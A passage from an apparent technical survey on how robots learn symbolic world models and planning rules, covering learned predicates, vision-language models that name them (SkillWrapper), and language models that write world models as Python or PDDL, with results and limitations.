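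### What it takes to read the symbols

The program numbers its symbols instead of naming them. To find out what a symbol means, the researchers drew 200 states from its distribution and averaged them into a picture. The rule for taking the bottle out of the cupboard requires five symbols.

| Symbol | What the averaged picture shows | What a person might call it |
|---|---|---|
| symbol1 | the robot in front of the cupboard | at-cupboard |
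| symbol3 | both arms folded away | hand-empty |
| symbol5 | the cupboard door open | cupboard-open |
| symbol6 | the switch upright | lamp-off |
| symbol11 | nothing in the cooler | cooler-empty |

Once someone has named the symbols, the rule is nearly as easy to read as a hand-written one, but the names depend on interpretation. The picture for symbol3 shows only folded arms, so naming the symbol requires knowing that the robot holds its arm differently when it carries something.

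The last line of the table is also strange, because taking a bottle from the cupboard shouldn't depend on the cooler. The model has no symbol for a bottle in the cupboard. There was only one bottle during training, so if it was in neither the cooler nor the hand, it had to be in the cupboard. If someone put a second bottle in the cooler, the model would wrongly rule out taking the one in the cupboard. A reader who took symbol3 and symbol11 together to mean "bottle-in-cupboard" would be right with only one bottle, but would miss this error.

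The rules also have no parameters such as the x in pick(x), so another bottle or another room would need new data. *Learning Portable Representations*, a follow-up, calls this a major shortcoming.

### STRIPS-WM finds predicates by constraint solving

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) starts from ordinary colour images. Each data point consists of an image before an action, a number identifying the action, and an image afterwards. Each number stands for a skill applied to particular things, so picking up a mug from two different places counts as two actions.

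A neural network compresses each image into a code of five or seven numbers, each with five possible values. It learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action, and to infer the action from the two codes. This training helps it keep the details that actions affect. Images with the same code become one node in a graph, and the recorded actions become arrows between nodes.

A constraint solver then gives every node a list of true-or-false predicates, and every action a set of preconditions and effects. It has to satisfy three requirements:

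- an action's preconditions are true wherever the data show that action
- its effects turn the predicates of the node before it into those of the node after it
- an action is impossible at a node where the data never show it.

The solver can break the last two at a penalty. Among the models with the lowest penalty, it selects those with the fewest effects and then the fewest preconditions. Finally, a second network learns to recognise the predicates in images, so a planner can work from photographs of the start and the goal.

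Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, where pick leads from A to B and place leads back. One predicate, b, is enough if it is false at A and true at B. The action pick requires b to be false and makes it true, and place does the opposite. Without the third requirement, the solver could drop both preconditions and still fit the data. When Ajith and Chamzas removed that requirement in their table-setting tests, the solver used only two different lists of predicates for the whole graph, and no plan succeeded.

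They tested three domains, with 200 pairs of start and goal images for each plan length. A plan counted as successful if it reached the goal in a hand-built graph of the true transitions.

| Domain | Recorded transitions | Actions | True states | Predicates | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stacking three blocks | 5,000 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 100% |
| table setting, simulated | 12,000 | 70 | 101 | 35 | fewer for longer plans |
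| table setting, real photographs | 3,000 | 64 | 71 | 35 | 100% |

With the photographs, the network produced 111 nodes for 71 true states. The solver repaired this by giving duplicate nodes the same predicates. Searching the unrepaired graph directly succeeded 93.5% of the time. The solver can't repair the opposite mistake, in which the network gives two different states the same code. LatPlan, an earlier system, produced a graph that merged the 16 block states into 13. With that graph, the solver raised the number of successful plans from 67 to 113 out of 600.

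Ajith and Chamzas prove that, for a given number of predicates, a solution without penalties exists exactly when some STRIPS model with that many predicates fits all the requirements. The proof covers the learned graph but not the simulated table setting, where some longer plans failed even though the learned rules reproduced every recorded transition.

The third requirement also treats actions that were never tried as impossible, so it can rule out actions that would have worked. Gaps in the data can also make plans longer. In one example from the simulated table, a person could reach the goal in four actions, but the shortest route through the recorded transitions took 20 because an arrangement along the four-action route had never occurred in the data.

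The photographs are real, but no physical robot carried out the plans. In a physics simulation, a robot arm that dropped or misplaced an object could often recover by taking a new image and planning again. It couldn't recover when an object landed between the marked places, because no predicate described such a state.

These rules are harder to read than those of the bottle robot. A person would describe picking up a banana with three changes: the hand is no longer empty, it holds the banana, and the banana has left its place. In the simulated table setting, the learned rule for picking the banana up from place 7 changes ten predicates, with names like b19 and b31. No predicate becomes true in all seven rules for picking up the banana, so none of them simply means "holding the banana". The solver looks for rules with few effects and preconditions, which doesn't ensure that each predicate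 matches something a person would recognise.

### Learning relations from a few demonstrations

*From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes LAMP, a system that needs no skills as input and learns predicates that do have parameters. It finds both the predicates and the high-level actions from a handful of demonstrations that record the positions of the robot and every object over time.

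LAMP looks at where objects are relative to each other. A gripper may pick up a plank anywhere on a table, but its position relative to the plank is similar each time. The program searches for small regions of relative positions that many demonstrations pass through, scoring each region by

(share of demonstrations that enter it) / (share of the space it occupies).

A region that every demonstration enters scores 100 if it makes up 1% of the space, but only 2 if it makes up half. Each high-scoring region becomes a predicate, such as gripper_plank_1, which is true when the gripper's position relative to a plank lies inside the region. A motion planner can then make the predicate true by choosing a position inside the region. Other predicates record whether a region still has room for another object.

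LAMP treats any change in predicates during a demonstration as an action, and groups actions that change the same predicates. Like SAM, it starts by taking everything that was true each time as a precondition. It then deletes conditions that never varied in the demonstrations and don't involve the objects being changed. This shortens the rules, but it could remove a real precondition that happened to be true throughout.

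Shah and colleagues tested LAMP on building structures from wooden planks, delivering items in a café and packing cans into a box. For the planks, they trained it on demonstrations by a free-floating gripper, then used the learned model with a two-armed robot, the ABB YuMi. The conference version, *From Real World to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava, 2025), reports that LAMP handled up to 18 times more objects than in training and performed about as well as hand-written models. The bottle robot's rules and STRIPS-WM's can't extend to new objects in this way. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because LAMP is given the exact position and type of every object, which a robot with a camera would first have to work out. Also, in the 2024 tests, a task counted as solved once the program had computed a full sequence of motions, whether or not a robot carried it out.

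LAMP's predicates are easier to interpret than b19 because their names show which kinds of object they relate. A person still has to look at sample positions to learn that gripper_plank_1 means holding. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by having a pretrained model propose predicates with meaningful names.

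## Letting vision-language models name the predicates

The bottle robot's symbol3 meant an empty hand, but people had to guess this from an averaged picture. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures, can name and define a predicate from the start. Yang and colleagues built SkillWrapper around one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which proposes the predicates and determines from camera images whether they are true.

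SkillWrapper starts with no predicates or rules, but engineers still supply the skills and the names and types of the objects. The robot photographs the scene before and after each attempt at a skill and records whether the attempt succeeded.

### From a contradiction to a new predicate

SkillWrapper repeats four steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes five sequences of skills, and the program chooses one.
2. The robot carries out the sequence, including skills that fail.
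3. The program looks for pairs of attempts that its current rules cannot explain, and asks GPT-5 for a predicate that would separate them.
4. It learns the rules again from all the recordings.

A contradiction needs both a success and a failure, so in step 1 the program uses its current rules to predict what share of the skills in each sequence will succeed. It favors sequences where that share is close to a target such as one half, and sequences containing pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried. It discards any sequence that another one beats on both criteria and picks at random from the rest.

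In step 4, the program groups a skill's successes by which predicates changed. Each group becomes a rule whose preconditions are whatever was true before every success in the group, much as in SAM. One skill can therefore have several rules. For example, picking a bowl off a plate leaves the plate free, while picking it off the table doesn't.

The following example of inventing a predicate takes its skill and predicates from an experiment with a robot arm, but the four attempts below are made up. The skill, Stack, puts an object on a plate. So far the program has only the predicates gripper_empty and holding.

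| Attempt | Holding the object | Result | Prediction of old rule | Prediction with plate_is_dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. teapot, clean plate | yes | success | success | success |
| 2. bowl, clean plate | yes | success | success | success |
| 3. teapot, dirty plate | yes | failure | success | failure |
| 4. bowl, clean plate | no | failure | failure | failure |

The old rule requires only that the robot is holding the object. Attempts 1 and 3 both meet that condition, but one succeeded and the other failed. The program gives GPT-5 the images from before these two attempts, and GPT-5 proposes plate_is_dirty, defined as visible traces of food on the plate's upper surface. GPT-5 then labels the new predicate true or false in each recorded image. The predicate is false before both successes, so "the plate is not dirty" becomes a precondition, and the new rule predicts all four results correctly.

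The program adds a predicate to the vocabulary if the new rules get more than a set share of the attempts right (60% in simulation, 50% on real robots). Here they get all of them right. Yang and colleagues describe this step as checking that the predicate improves the model, but their published algorithm doesn't compare the new rules' score with the old rule's. The old rule already got three of the four attempts right, so a useless predicate that left the score at 75% would also pass. The contradiction would remain, and the program would request another predicate.

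A misread image can have the same result. If GPT-5 labeled the plate as dirty both before and after attempt 2, "not dirty" would no longer be true before every success. The rule would lose that precondition and again predict that attempt 3 succeeds.

The program also checks for a second kind of contradiction, in which a success and a failure appear to change the same things. Most predicates come from the first kind, because an effect usually matters only when another skill depends on it. But no later skill depended on whether peanut butter was on the bread, so without the second kind SkillWrapper would have had no predicate for it.

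### What the proofs cover

Yang and colleagues call a model correct if it captures exactly which states each skill can succeed from and which states it can end in when it succeeds. They prove that a correct model learned by SkillWrapper is sound, meaning that its plans lead to the predicted states, and complete, meaning that it contains a plan for every problem the skills can solve. They assume that the camera images show everything relevant and that a skill always has the same result in the same state.

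The soundness proof doesn't cover any plan that passes through a state where two rules for the same skill apply and predict different effects, which excludes many plans. In the published rules for a simulated kitchen, one rule for picking food up from a work surface predicts that the surface will then be empty. A more general rule for the same skill requires only that the hand is empty, the food has nothing on top of it and the robot isn't already holding it, and predicts no change to the surface. Both rules apply whenever the robot takes food off a surface, so the guarantee covers no plan that includes this step. The rules that a human expert wrote for comparison have the same overlap.

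A second theorem guarantees that once the program has resolved every contradiction, the model matches all the recorded attempts on whether each skill could start and whether it succeeded. This is true even if GPT-5 has misread some images, since the theorem covers only the recordings.

To say anything about new situations, Yang and colleagues need GPT-5 to judge every predicate correctly and the number of possible models, |H|, to be finite. After K rounds of exploration, the chance that the model's average error rate is still above ε is then at most

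|H| e^(−Kε).

The error therefore approaches zero as K grows. But the paper's upper bound on |H| is so large that, with the six predicates, five skills and five objects of the robot-arm experiment, the formula requires more than 10⁷⁵ rounds to get the error below 5%. SAM's comparable formula required 500 recordings in the two-action kitchen. The new theorem shows that the method converges in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether it works after a few rounds.

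### A simulated kitchen and two real robots

The robot had five skills and worked in a simulated kitchen with six objects, including lettuce, a burger patty and a stove. The test set contained 20 easy problems that need at most 7 steps, 20 hard ones that need at most 15, and 10 impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists. Each method could try up to ten plans per problem. The table gives average percentages over five runs.

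| Method | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| the simulator's own predicates, learned rules | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| ViLa, which asks a vision-language model for each next action | 46 | 14 | 20 |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| predicates proposed in batches, without contradictions | 23 | 2 | 63 |
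| SkillWrapper without scoring the sequences | 76 | 24 | 80 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |

The methods differ most on the hard problems. The simulator's eight predicates can describe every state, but none of them represents whether an object has nothing on top of it, so a planner using them kept trying to pull food out from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented the missing predicate, top_surface_clear, and solved nearly twice as many hard problems.

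A high score in the last column doesn't by itself show that a model is good. With random exploration, the robot rarely got as far as cooking or cutting anything, so its model yielded few plans of any kind and was credited with recognising every impossible problem. SkillWrapper's 100% is stronger evidence because it also solved many of the possible problems.

When GPT-5 proposed predicates in batches, it kept adding them after the vocabulary was sufficient, and the rules accumulated many needless preconditions. SkillWrapper sometimes had a milder form of this problem. In one case, the extra predicate on_cutting_board split the recordings into groups so small that accidental conditions remained in the rules, as they did in SAM's model after a few examples with dry cups.

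The first real robot was a Franka arm that could pick up, place, stack, pour and wipe. SkillWrapper explored three small settings for one round each, and Yang and colleagues then tested the learned model on a table with all five objects: a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. In the training settings it solved 77% of the problems, compared with 67% for the expert's rules and 47% for ViLa. On the full table it needed an average of 4.0 attempted plans per problem, and the expert's rules needed 5.3. With only five problems of each kind and three runs, the lead over the expert may be luck. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be better at judging predicates it has defined itself. SkillWrapper recognised only 67% of the impossible problems, so for the rest the planner produced plans that could not work.

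The second robot had two arms and made peanut-butter bread. Its mistakes were permanent because it couldn't pick up a dropped knife, put down the jar or clean the bread. SkillWrapper still overtook all the comparison methods in five rounds of 15 skill executions. All the experiments together took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5, which cost $96.59.

### Processes that run without the robot

SkillWrapper's rules describe the state at the moment a skill ends. But after a robot turns on a tap, the jug fills while the robot does something else. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, describe a system that learns such background processes along with the predicates they need. Each process has conditions that must be true when it starts and remain true until it finishes, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay. In a simulated task of boiling water, the system learned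 these three, among others:

| Process | Conditions | Effect | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| filling | the tap is on and the jug is under it | JugIsFull | 33 time steps |
| heating | the burner is on, the jug is on it, and JugIsFull is true | JugIsHot | 18 time steps |
| spilling | the tap is on and no jug is under it | NotSpilling becomes false | 1 time step |

The planner jumps from one change of state to the next without simulating every moment in between. It can also choose to wait until any predicate changes. The delays in the model's processes let it overlap tasks. For example, switching on the burner takes about 32 steps in the learned model, so the robot can do that while the jug fills. When Liang and colleagues gave all the processes in a hand-written model the same delay, its success rate fell to near zero.

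The robot starts with one or two demonstrations, some basic predicates and the rules for its own actions. To find the processes, the program sets aside every change that the robot's actions explain and groups the rest by effect. For each group, it lists what was true at the start of every example. A language model picks out plausible sets of conditions from this list, and the program chooses the one with the best Bayesian score, which balances fit to the data against simplicity. Without the language model, there were up to 2⁵⁰ sets to consider.

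Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes candidate predicates from the demonstrations and then writes them as short Python functions, whereas other systems have a language model write the entire world model as code. The program starts with no predicates and adds candidates one at a time, looking for a small set that makes planning work. A set scores higher if the planner's plans resemble the successful demonstrations and take less computation to find. For example, without JugIsFull, nothing makes the planner wait at the tap, so it might put an empty jug on the burner. With the predicate, its plan can match the demonstration, in which the jug is filled first. This method can select such a predicate from a successful demonstration, whereas SkillWrapper would need a failed attempt before inventing it.

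Liang and colleagues tested the system on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated settings, usually with more objects than in training. The table shows the average percentage solved over five runs.

| Setting | Hand-written model | ExoPredicator | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| filling cups with coffee | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0 |
| watering plants from a jug of the matching colour | 92.0 | 93.3 | 0 |
| boiling water without spilling | 100 | 92.7 | 0 |
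| toppling dominoes | 97.3 | 98.7 | 62.0 |
| blowing a ball through a maze with fans | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0 |

The 62% score on dominoes without any learning has the same cause as the perfect score for random exploration in the kitchen. Some of the domino tasks are impossible, and a model with no rules for falling dominoes classifies most tasks as impossible. VisualPredicator, an earlier system that learns STRIPS-style rules, did much worse even though Liang and colleagues gave it all the predicates it needed. It had to treat filling and heating as effects of the robot waiting, and it couldn't represent their different delays.

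The failures in the boiling task involve spills. Water spills when there is no jug under the tap or when the jug there is already full, but ExoPredicator learned only the first cause. Its learning method allows only one process for each effect, so the model can include both causes only if a single predicate covers them. The hand-written model has such a predicate, NoJugAtFaucetOrAtFaucetAndFilled. Anyone reading the learned rule can see that it leaves out full jugs, which would be much harder to notice in a network's weights.

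### What a name is worth

A name like JugIsFull is only as reliable as the grounding procedure that decides when it is true. In ExoPredicator, that procedure is a Python function that reads features of the jug from the simulator, so a person can look up which number counts as full. Liang and colleagues deliberately did not address how to get such numbers from a camera.

SkillWrapper works from camera images, and its equivalent predicate is mug_full, which GPT-5 defined as the contents reaching the inner rim. The human expert's predicate for the same purpose, container_filled, is true if the mug has anything in it. When the mug is half full, the expert's predicate is true and GPT-5's is false, so only GPT-5's version would let the robot pour more. Anyone can read the definition, but the only way to check how GPT-5 applies it to an image is to compare its answers with a person's.

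The acceptance test checks whether GPT-5's answers help separate successes from failures, but it doesn't make this comparison. Suppose the dirty plate was always in shadow during exploration, and GPT-5's answers depended on the shadow, not the dirt. The predicate plate_is_dirty would still pass with a perfect score, and a person would have no reason to doubt its name until the robot treated a clean plate in shadow as dirty.

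Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's answers by hand. On the Franka arm, it was right 86.7% of the time on average. It judged mug_full, plate_is_dirty and two other predicates correctly in every image, but gripper_empty and holding in only 60% each. The sponge caused the errors, possibly because its colour was close to the background's. These two predicates accounted for all the planning failures in that experiment. GPT-5 usually got both wrong in the same image, so its description of the scene was false in roughly 40% of images.

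With the two-armed robot, accuracy was 98.5%, but the planner needs all twelve predicates to be right at once. If the errors were independent, that would happen in 0.985¹², or about 83%, of the images. Even one wrong predicate can ruin a plan by making the planner skip a necessary step or find that no action is possible. Most of the failures came from Coated, which should be true when there is peanut butter on the knife. It was right 88.3% of the time.

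Changes to the scene made some predicates less reliable. Accuracy at judging whether the knife was in its container dropped to 73% when heavy shadows fell on the objects. Accuracy for stacked_on also fell to 73% with different objects on the Franka arm's table, and Yang and colleagues note that GPT-5 can mistake a small plate for a saucer. Moving the camera helped in one case, on the Franka arm, where GPT-5 judged every predicate correctly from close to the objects but misjudged holding in 20% of the images from further away. These checks used small sets of images, so the percentages are rough. Newer models may also see better than GPT-5, but a model with a higher average accuracy could still get one object, like the sponge, wrong nearly every time.

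Names also affect which predicates the system can invent. SkillWrapper's instructions to GPT-5 allow only properties that are visible in an image and rule out vague ones such as "graspable". This makes the predicates easier to check, but if a robot fails to lift a cup because the cup is too heavy, no permitted predicate describes the reason.

### Skills that predict their own effects

Quartey describes PACTS (Predicate-Action Skills), which help a robot check its predicates while it acts. Each time a skill runs, a neural network outputs a short series of movements and predicts which predicates will be true after each one.

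The network learns both from demonstrations. If x is the series of movements, z the series of predicate values (each between 0 and 1) and o the current observation, it learns the joint distribution

p(x, z | o).

In one version, training adds random noise to the movements and predicate values from a demonstration, and the network learns to predict the noise. To use the skill, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, generating the movements and predicate values together.

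Producing the movement and its predicted outcome together matters when there is more than one way to act. If half of the demonstrations push a block left and half push it right, and one network samples the movement while another independently samples the outcome, the two samples will match only half the time. The robot might push the block left while the planner's predicted outcome has it on the right. Sampling the two jointly can pair each movement with its own outcome.

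During execution, the planner picks a skill, the robot makes the first movement, and the network runs again on the new camera image. The program counts a predicate as true if its value is above 0.5. When all the skill's intended effects are true, or the skill ends for another reason, the planner makes a new plan from the updated predicates. Suppose the robot is lifting a cup. While the fingers are closing, the value of holding(cup) may be 0.2, so the lift continues. Once the value reaches 0.9, the planner moves on to placing the cup. If the cup then slips, the next images show an empty hand, and the value should fall. The planner can add another lift when the current skill ends.

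For this monitoring, the program takes the network's predicted values for the next moment as the robot's current state, although the network produced them before the camera recorded that moment. New images influence later predictions, but the method has no separate measurement to check the predictions against. A network that mistakes a tea towel for the cup could go on predicting holding(cup) throughout the lift. An independent check, such as asking a vision-language model about the new image, would catch the error unless both models made the same mistake. Quartey also cautions that the values aren't necessarily calibrated, so a predicate with a value of 0.9 may be true much less than 90% of the time.

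Quartey evaluated PACTS in PushBarrier, a simulated two-dimensional task in which the robot has to press a button to open a barrier, then push a T-shaped and an L-shaped block to their goals and line them up. Two more simulated tasks, set in a kitchen and at a coffee machine, come from RoboMimic, a collection of robot demonstrations and tests. The comparisons included networks that output only movements, networks that output only predicates, and a network with separate outputs for movements and predicates. The evaluation measured how well the movements worked, how accurate the predicates were and, separately, whether the two agreed. In PushBarrier, a planner combined the learned skills into new sequences and replanned after deliberate interference. A real robot also used planned sequences of PACTS skills to pack four coloured cubes into a container.

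People wrote the predicates and PDDL rules that the planner used in these experiments. They also marked the demonstration frames in which predicates changed, and a program filled in the predicate values for the frames between. PACTS therefore needs predicates before it can learn skills, whereas SkillWrapper starts with existing skills and learns predicates to describe them. If a wet cup slips, PACTS may detect the failure, but it can't add a predicate for wetness. SkillWrapper could treat the failure with the wet cup and an earlier success with a dry one as a contradiction, and prompt the vision-language model for a new predicate, if the water is visible in the image.

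## World models that language models write as programs

SkillWrapper gets predicates from a vision-language model and works out the rules with a fixed procedure. A language model can also write the rules itself, as an ordinary computer program. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), GPT-4 writes a Python function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. This function is the world model, and a planner runs it to compare sequences of actions. GPT-4 writes a second function that computes the reward and checks whether the goal has been reached.

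The method leaves grounding to engineers, who supply each state as a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. It also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state.

### A wrong prediction and its repair

WorldCoder works in a loop:

1. The agent, the software that chooses actions, tries at least ten random actions and records what each one changes.
2. GPT-4 receives seven of these recorded transitions and writes a program that reproduces them.
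3. The software runs the program on every recorded transition.
4. If a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the program, the wrong prediction and the true outcome, and rewrites the code.
5. Once the program fits, the planner uses it to act. Each action adds a recording, and a new contradiction sends the program back for repair.

In a made-up example, GPT-4 has seen a few successful lifts and writes this:

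```python
def transition(state, action):
    new = deepcopy(state)
    x = new[action.object]
    if action.name == "pick" and x.place == "table":
        x.place = "hand"
    return new
```

The program copies the state and looks up the object. If the object is on the table, the program moves it to the hand. Then the robot tries pick(cup) while holding the bowl, and nothing happens.

| | Cup | Bowl |
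|---|---|---|
| before pick(cup) | table | hand |
| program's prediction | hand | hand |
| recorded outcome | table | hand |

GPT-4 can repair the program by adding a check for an empty hand:

```python
    hand_empty = all(o.place != "hand" for o in new.values())
    if action.name == "pick" and x.place == "table" and hand_empty:
        x.place = "hand"
```

This is the precondition an engineer would have written. But GPT-4 could have written a program that checks only that the bowl is not in the hand. That program would also fit all the recordings, but it would wrongly predict that the robot can pick up the cup while holding a spoon.

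### Preferring programs in which the goal is reachable

If the first ten actions never moved anything, a program in which no action has any effect fits them perfectly. A planner using it would find no plan and learn nothing more. WorldCoder therefore looks for programs that meet two requirements:

- for every recorded transition from s to s′ by action a, the program returns s′
- from the starting state, at least one sequence of actions leads to a positive reward in the program.

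To meet the second requirement, GPT-4 has to guess how untried actions might work. The agent then tries the resulting plan. Either the plan reaches the goal, or a step turns out differently than predicted and gives GPT-4 a new counterexample. SAM, by contrast, rules out every action that the recordings don't prove possible.

Tang and colleagues show the successive programs for a grid game in which the agent must pick up a box behind a locked door. One version let the agent walk through the locked door, and another let it pick up a key by standing on it. A later version let the agent pick up the box while still carrying the key, because it lacked the check for an empty hand that was also missing in the example above. Each time, the plan failed and GPT-4 corrected the code.

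They also prove that the agent reaches its goal after at most

D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the number of actions needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one rules out some program that all the others allow, which limits how many counterexamples the agent can need. If D were 20 and K were 15, it would need at most 320 actions.

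The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, that the true rules are among the programs considered, and that GPT-4 always finds a program meeting both requirements. K is unknown for Python programs of realistic length and could be enormous. If the robot can break a cup, no sequence of actions can restore it, so D is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

### How many interactions it needed

WorldCoder learned from far fewer actions than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. In the game with the locked door, WorldCoder learned a correct model in at most 100 actions, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had not solved the game after 300 million. WorldCoder also failed in that game without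 the requirement that the goal be reachable. The requirement made little difference in Sokoban, because frequent rewards already guide the agent.

Much of this advantage comes from GPT-4's training data, which almost certainly included text about Sokoban, whereas PPO started from nothing. But this knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since a language model that chose each move directly solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a modified Sokoban with teleporters, including the rule that a box on a teleporter blocks it. Writing the Sokoban model cost about $15, after which the planner could use it without calling GPT-4 again.

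In AlfWorld, a simulated household, WorldCoder wrote a program of over 250 lines and usually needed about 20 exploratory steps to complete its first task.

### Many small programs, and programs with chance

A single program becomes harder to repair as it grows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Every program gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the model multiplies them:

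p(outcome) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

The weight θ sets how much each program counts. Training chooses the weights that make the recordings most probable, then drops programs whose weights are close to zero. Suppose one program with weight 1 gives a wet cup a 90% chance of slipping, and another with weight 0.5 gives it 20%. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.9 × √0.2 ≈ 0.40 for slipping and 0.1 × √0.8 ≈ 0.09 for staying put. Scaled to sum to 1, these give a combined chance of slipping of about 82%.

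For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World produced over 4,000 lines of code from a demonstration of less than a minute. WorldCoder's model had fewer than 100 lines and let the player "fly" around the map. On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the whole next state correctly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. Plans made with PoE-World's model succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts. Without its rules against physically impossible scenes, only 2 of 9 succeeded, although the accuracy barely changed, at 30%. A model's average accuracy can therefore fail to reflect the errors that matter most for planning.

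Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, model chance and facts the robot can't see. Their language model writes short programs that draw random numbers, for example to represent a sensor that is right 85% of the time. They score a program by the share of recordings to which it assigns a probability above zero. This test is lenient because a program that treats every outcome as barely possible gets a perfect score. In one of their grid games, a model learned only from demonstrations led the agent into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava was deadly. They also applied the method to a Boston Dynamics Spot robot searching for an apple, using ten demonstrations that a person gave by steering it with a keyboard.

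### Adding missing physics, tested on a robot

In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a language model proposes the form of a physical law, and numerical fitting sets its constants. Fitting can't help if none of the proposed programs contains the right mechanism.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar division in *EMPIRIC*, which they tested on a physical robot. As in Neural-Fly, the known physics stays fixed and the system learns only what is missing. A standard physics engine predicts motion and contact, while Claude Opus 5 writes code for mechanisms the engine lacks, such as glue, wind or heating water. This code can track things that no sensor shows. For example, two blocks look the same before and after the glue between them sets, so the program adds up how long they have touched and joins them once that time passes a threshold.

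The system estimates the threshold from noisy observations as a range of plausible values. To rate a plan, it simulates the plan with many values drawn from this range. If a plan works with 16 of 20 drawn values, its estimated chance of success is 80%. When the chance is too low, the system can look for another plan or run an experiment. It rates an experiment by the information it should provide,

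H(average of r) − average of H(r),

where r is the probability of seeing a certain result under each drawn value, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the values say that a gust of wind will certainly move a domino and half say that it certainly won't, the experiment provides one full bit. If every value gives a 50% chance, it provides none. Bongard's four-legged robot chose its movements on a similar principle.

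In five simulated domains, EMPIRIC solved every task in all 25 runs. A version modelled on WorldCoder, which had to write its model without building on the physics engine, did so in 16 runs, as did an agent with no supplied simulator. When EMPIRIC ignored uncertainty, it succeeded in only 21 runs. Most of the benefit of estimating uncertainty came from a task with balloons that could burst against the ceiling, because the robot couldn't undo a mistake.

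The physical robot had an electric fan and two dominoes, and was not given the wind's strength or the dominoes' masses. It blew the fan once at each domino. From this, the system learned a wind force that fades after the fan stops, and estimated both masses. The robot then had to get the heavier domino into a patch where, according to the model, the wind could not push it. It stood the lighter domino upwind so that it would fall and knock the heavier one in. The model predicted a slide of 10.1 ± 2.3 centimetres, and the domino slid 9.9 centimetres.

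This result is impressive for two experiments, but it comes from one recorded run of one task. Engineers also gave the system the scene's geometry and the relevant object features. In simulation, a typical run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent that was not given a simulator.

A language model that writes both a robot's controller and the code that checks it may make the same mistake in both, such as misjudging how far a drawer must open. In *Predictive Code Worlds*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026) therefore cause failures deliberately during development, for example by pushing an opened drawer back. They let a check influence the robot only if it has classified enough of these cases correctly. When an approved check detects a failure, the robot returns to the earliest step whose result no longer holds.

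On 80 simulated tasks, this system succeeded 89.4% of the time with a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash, compared with 63.8% for an earlier system using the same model. Most of the gain came from having the model write down the state, the effects of actions and the goal before writing the controller. The strongest language models almost always succeed on this benchmark anyway, so the method mainly helps weaker ones.

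### PDDL actions drafted by GPT-4

A language model can also write PDDL, which is less expressive than Python but works with any standard planner. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of a robot's actions. GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects of one action at a time, creating predicates as it went. It then went through all the actions again with the full list of predicates, because an early action might need a predicate that it had created later.

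| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| delivering packages | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| changing a tyre | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Only three of the 59 errors were in syntax, which a validation program can detect. Graduate students who knew PDDL found the other 56, which included missing preconditions. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object did not check whether anything was stacked on top of it, even though a suitable predicate was available. Some errors were harmless redundancies.

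People described the mistakes in ordinary English, and GPT-4 rewrote the rules. Correcting the 56 factual errors took 59 messages, because one correction had to be repeated and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. The message count excludes people's main effort, which is understanding every action well enough to notice what is wrong. Once corrected, a rule can be reused in every later plan. With the corrected models, a standard planner solved 95% of the household tasks and 100% of the delivery tasks, whereas GPT-4 planning by itself solved 15% and 0%. The researchers supplied the initial facts, and no physical robot carried out the plans.

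Newer language models vary widely in how well they write PDDL. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Flash produced PDDL that led to applicable plans for 89.6% of problems, but only 6.6% of Llama 4 Scout's output was free of syntax errors. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 solved 47% to 55% of the PDDL tasks, while Qwen3-Coder solved fewer than 8%, largely because it wrote Python instead. These failures were all easy to detect because the planner either received no usable model or found no plan, rather than finding a valid plan that was wrong.

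Other work automates the corrections. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses feedback from plans and from landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Repair results still vary by domain. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), one model repaired the Floortile domain perfectly, but that model and two others failed on Freecell.

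PDDL that yields a plan may still describe the wrong problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore scores GPT-5.5 separately on whether its output passes operational checks and whether it matches the intended problem. Unlike the count by Guan and colleagues, these scores don't show how many factual errors a person would still have to find.

### What checking the code can establish

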